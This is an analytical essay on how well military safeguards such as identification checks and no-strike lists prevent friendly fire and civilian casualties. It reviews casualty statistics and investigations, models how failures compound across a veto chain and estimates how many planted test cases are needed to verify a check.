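No armed force appears to publish a count of the attacks that its checks have stopped. Investigators may write a 150-page report when a crew shoots down a friendly jet, but nobody writes one when a valid identification reply makes a crew hold fire. The public record therefore consists almost entirely of failures. It shows roughly how often forces hit friends and civilians by mistake, but the number of mistakes that a veto prevents has to be estimated.

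### Successes that nobody records

A few near misses are known because someone happened to describe them. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more armoured vehicles appeared, heading the same way. Radio reports had placed all friendly vehicles behind the unit. According to *Who Goes There*, a gunner noticed that the wheels looked hot on the thermal sight, as those of American infantry vehicles do, and called out to hold fire. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* describes a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved for a different view and saw that they were children. In both cases people looked again and no fixed rule was involved, so the stories are weak evidence for vetoes, but a force would need to record events like these.

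Even a complete log of refusals would not measure how many lives the checks saved. Staff might propose the same hospital five times, or a lawyer might have rejected it anyway. Some refused targets would be lawful. Refusals might also rise because the targeting software got worse and proposed more protected sites. For each refusal, the log would need to include the aimpoint, the rule that blocked the strike, the database entry with its date, and the name of anyone who lifted the block.

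Analysts could investigate a random sample of refusals to see how many of the sites were protected, and a random sample of completed strikes to see what the check missed. The strikes investigated now are far from a random sample. Khan (2021) explains in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* that most reviews of civilian deaths begin when a news outlet, charity or other outsider reports the deaths.

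People also have to be willing to report their own near misses. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) suggests copying the Air Force's safety investigations, which do not lead to punishment and whose results go directly into mission preparation. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an assessment by RAND and CNA for the Pentagon, found that investigations of civilian deaths, by contrast, could carry the stigma of a disciplinary process, that staff treated each one as a separate event, and that few people saw the results. The Pentagon was not organised to follow trends over time. The assessment recommended a centre of excellence for civilian protection, which the Pentagon created in 2022 and Hegseth later cut back.

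### Friendly fire

Military writers long assumed that about 2 percent of a force's casualties came from its own side. In the Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent, and caused 72 of the 467 non-fatal injuries, or 15 percent. *Who Goes There* concluded that the old figure had probably been wrong all along. In the few earlier cases where researchers had examined the casualties closely, the share was much higher:

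| Casualties examined | Share of deaths | Share of wounded |
|---|---:|---:|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15% | 11% |
| Bougainville autopsies, 1944 | 24% | not applicable |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | at least 10% | not given |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 24% | 15% |

The Vietnam figure is a minimum because it covers only four types of weapon that the enemy almost certainly did not have. Steinweg's Army study of the historical evidence, *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, put the usual rate at 10 to 15 percent, whereas *Who Goes There* suggested that 15 to 20 percent might be normal. The surveys covered particular units in particular campaigns, so they cannot show which estimate is right, but none found a rate close to 2 percent.

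Better evidence probably explains part of the apparent rise in friendly fire in 1991. Only American forces fired depleted-uranium rounds, which left traces on the vehicles they hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* argues that the 2 percent estimate might never have been widely accepted if earlier investigators had had such evidence. Occasionally they did have it. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in the Second World War, the crew of the cruiser USS Atlanta found 19 shell hits marked with green dye, the colour that the American cruiser San Francisco used.

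Friendly fire's share of casualties is a poor measure of how well the checks work, because it depends on how many soldiers the enemy kills. If Iraqi forces had killed 1,000 more Americans, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3 percent of the total. Some analysts instead compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy losses, which gives less than 0.2 percent for the Gulf War. Calculating a success rate for the checks would require knowing how many times somebody aimed at a friend and then held fire.

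None of the 35 was in an aircraft. Ground weapons killed 24 of them and weapons launched from the air killed 11. Armies were only starting to develop IFF for land vehicles at the time. At least eight died because a missile or shell malfunctioned, which no identification check could have prevented. The coalition shot down none of its own aircraft, but IFF was not the only reason. Commanders had also imposed very restrictive rules, including the order that kept Patriot batteries from firing at aircraft.

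According to Army figures on 58 direct-fire incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, 26 percent were due to misidentification and 45 percent to poor coordination. IFF could have prevented more than the 26 percent, because a friendly reply could also stop a shot at, for example, a tank crew that got lost and drove in front of its neighbours. In one computer simulation of land combat, either perfect identification or perfect knowledge of everyone's position was enough to eliminate fratricide.

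RAND looked at 18 friendly kills in exercises at the Army's National Training Center. In half of them, the shooter could have avoided the mistake just by knowing where a neighbouring unit was, and in another third, by knowing where a single vehicle was. In the remaining sixth, the victim was so close to the opposing force that only an IFF device could have reliably prevented the mistake.

Later data are limited. Stars and Stripes (2003) reported that friendly fire had injured dozens of American service members in 17 months in Afghanistan, but gave no total to calculate a rate from. The Mode 5 trials of 2011 to 2013 did not produce a public identification rate either.

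Wrongful vetoes are just as hard to count. *Who Goes There* warns that very strict rules can increase total losses, because the enemy kills more soldiers than the rules save. After the Gulf War, critics alleged that strict identification requirements had let an Iraqi fighter escape and that it later shot down an American jet. The Pentagon believed, but was not certain, that a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet. If so, the identification requirements did not cause the loss.

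### Mistaken identity and unseen civilians

A collateral damage estimate covers civilians near a real target but not those mistaken for fighters, so how much harm it can prevent depends on how often strikes hit each group. Larry Lewis, the CNA researcher who criticised the Pentagon for not testing its estimates, wrote *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the Joint Staff. The paper names misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and CNA attributes about half of the incidents there to it. According to CNA, the military's early attempts to reduce the harm failed because it had assumed that it was hitting valid targets with civilians nearby.

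Khan obtained 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, of which the military had judged 216 credible. According to these records, misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of the credible cases. But at the strike sites that the New York Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

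Some of the gap between a half and 17 percent may be real, since the Afghan cases include soldiers shooting at drivers who did not stop at checkpoints, while Khan studied only air strikes. The 4 percent figure is almost certainly too low, as Lewis and a colleague argued in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Joint Staff review. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties* reports their reasoning that military personnel are generally unaware of a misidentification when it happens, so interviewing them will not reveal it.

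In July 2016, an American task force struck the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 Islamic State fighters. Its investigation later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have been "intermixed" with the fighters, which would make this a case of collateral damage. The journalist Azmat Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers, and survivors said there was no sign of fighters near the houses. If the survivors were right, the task force had misidentified the target.

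Much of the evidence that misidentification is a leading cause of harm comes from Lewis's work. The visits to strike sites provide useful separate evidence, although the sites were not a random sample.

At the same sites, an even more common problem was the military's failure to notice civilians, which was a factor in 37 percent of the credible cases and nearly three-quarters of the casualties. A strike can involve both mistakes, so the percentages overlap. CNA likewise found that most collateral harm came from something planners had not anticipated, such as people hidden in a building. CNA also lists weapons that miss and secondary explosions among these causes, but does not say how often the blast was larger than expected.

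Defense Daily notes that comparing estimates with actual deaths, as Lewis called for, might also reveal overestimates. In those cases, the limits may be blocking some strikes unnecessarily.

In more than half of the cases the military judged credible, one or two civilians entered the target area after the aircraft had fired. A check before launch cannot detect them. Some would have been visible earlier if the drone's camera had covered a wider area, and using a weapon that can be diverted in flight might save others.

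Khan also found cases in which the military had taken a school, a bakery or a hospital off the no-strike list after wrongly concluding that only the enemy used it. In February 2017 analysts preparing a strike on a hospital in Mosul saw children there in images from the week before. They decided that attacking at night would solve the problem. The strike killed four civilians and injured six.

Even the number of deaths is disputed. Nextgov's *After 20 Years of Civilian Drone Strike Deaths* (2022) compares independent estimates of 490 to 1,118 civilian deaths in Syria in 2019 with the Pentagon's figure of 21. These counts differ by a factor of at least 23, so nobody can use them to calculate a reliable failure rate.

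The best evidence that restraint reduces harm comes from Afghanistan. Reliable counts began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. Commanders then tightened the rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and CNA reports that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. Harm per operation also fell, so the drop was not only due to fewer operations. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness and no increase in friendly casualties.

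These measures were orders and training, not automatic vetoes, so the 20 percent figure is not an estimate of how much harm a veto would prevent. CNA was also judging changes it had helped design. Still, the Afghan experience is fair evidence that stricter rules don't have to lead to more soldiers' deaths, at least in a counterinsurgency.

### Multiplying the four conditions

Without a measured success rate, the four conditions for a successful veto can at least show where protection is lost. Suppose that somebody has recorded 95 percent of protected sites, 90 percent of those records are current, the check runs and finds the match for 98 percent of the current records, and commanders honour 97 percent of the refusals. All four figures are invented. The share of protected sites that the veto saves is

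0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.81.

If 20 of 1,000 recommended targets are protected sites, the veto saves about 16 of them and forces strike the other four. Each step in the process seems reliable by itself, but together the steps fail to protect almost a fifth of the sites.

| Condition | Share that pass | Sites still protected, out of 20 | Sites struck if this link alone were perfect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
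| Recorded | 95% | 19.0 | 2.9 |
| Record current | 90% | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Checked and matched | 98% | 16.8 | 3.4 |
| Refusal honoured | 97% | 16.3 | 3.2 |

Perfect matching software would reduce the expected number of sites struck only from 3.7 to 3.4. Keeping every record current would halve it.

The calculation counts sites, not the people in them, so four sites could be four empty clinics or four full schools. An army with limited staff should therefore start by rechecking the sites that hold the most people.

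### Ten times the targets

Ten times as many targets at the same rates would produce ten times as many misses. Of 10,000 targets, 200 would be protected sites, and forces would strike about 37 of them. To bring that back to four, each of the four links would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

The rates are unlikely to stay the same as the pace rises. If analysts could keep only 80 percent of records current, and hurried commanders honoured only 90 percent of refusals, the veto would save 67 percent of the protected sites. Forces would then strike about 66 of the 200, so ten times the targets would have produced almost 18 times the misses.

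Slower targeting is not automatically safer. Staff can use the extra time to check a site, but their evidence also gets older, so a recent check helps however long approval takes. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. In March 2017, American strikes killed at least ten civilians in the Syrian town of Tabqa. According to Khan, the intelligence on two of the buildings came from single reports that were months old, because commanders had held the targets back until allied troops were ready to advance.

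### When one fault breaks several links

The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. Within a single chain, this assumption has a limited effect because a site can lose its protection only once. The veto would save 80 percent of sites if every failure hit a different site, and could save up to 90 percent if the same sites failed at several links.

The assumption matters much more when an army adds a second check. An independent check that also saved 81 percent of the protected sites that reached it would cut the number struck from 3.7 to 0.7, but a check that used the same faulty records as the first might not save any more sites.

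A fault can also concentrate the misses on a few days. Suppose staff check 1,000 targets a day, and on one day in 50 the database is unavailable and the software allows every attack by default. The average number of sites struck per day would rise only from 3.7 to 4.1, but on a day when the database was down, forces would strike all 20 sites.

The most dangerous overlap is between the check and the recommendation, because protected sites with wrong records are more likely to reach a target list. Suppose the database covers 10,000 protected sites, 1,000 of them with stale records. The targeting software recommends one in 1,000 of the sites with current records and one in 100 of those with stale records, because some stale records still describe a military building. It will therefore recommend nine sites with current records and ten with stale ones.

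An auditor who sampled the whole database would correctly report that 90 percent of the records were current, but only 47 percent would be current among the protected sites on the target list. If the other three rates stayed the same, the veto would save 43 percent of those sites instead of 81 percent, and forces would strike about 11 out of 20 instead of four. A common-cause failure like the one at Minab can make a check perform much worse in use than in an audit, so auditors should measure the rates among proposed targets.

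### How many planted cases a test needs

Testers can measure a check directly by planting protected sites among the proposed targets and counting how many it misses. A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that the check works. A check that misses 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent trials without a miss. Zero misses in 300 trials therefore supports a miss rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. More generally, after *n* trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

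| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Waiting for real cases to test the checks would take too long. If 2 percent of targets are protected sites, finding 300 of them would take 15,000 targets, more than American forces struck in 38 days in Iran. Staff would also have to find out afterwards which targets had been protected sites, whereas testers already know this for the cases they plant.

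The trials must be independent. If testers try ten aimpoints at each of 30 hospitals, they get 300 results. But if the result depends mainly on each hospital's database entry, the test amounts to only 30 trials, and a perfect score rules out only a miss rate above about 10 percent.

The result also applies only to cases like those in the test. If every planted case is a hospital with a current entry, the test measures only the matching software. Somebody has to compile a separate sample of sites, for example by visiting towns or asking local health officials, and look for them in the database to find out how many are missing from the list. Testers also have to plant cases during a realistic exercise, without telling commanders which ones they are, to find out whether commanders honour refusals. A test in clear weather with working radios gives little information about how the checks perform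 on a night when half the radios have failed.

Planting test cases in a live operation would test the whole chain under real pressure, but if the check missed one, the operation could bomb a working hospital. The testers would need a separate block on the planted coordinates, closer to the weapon and independent of the check they were testing.
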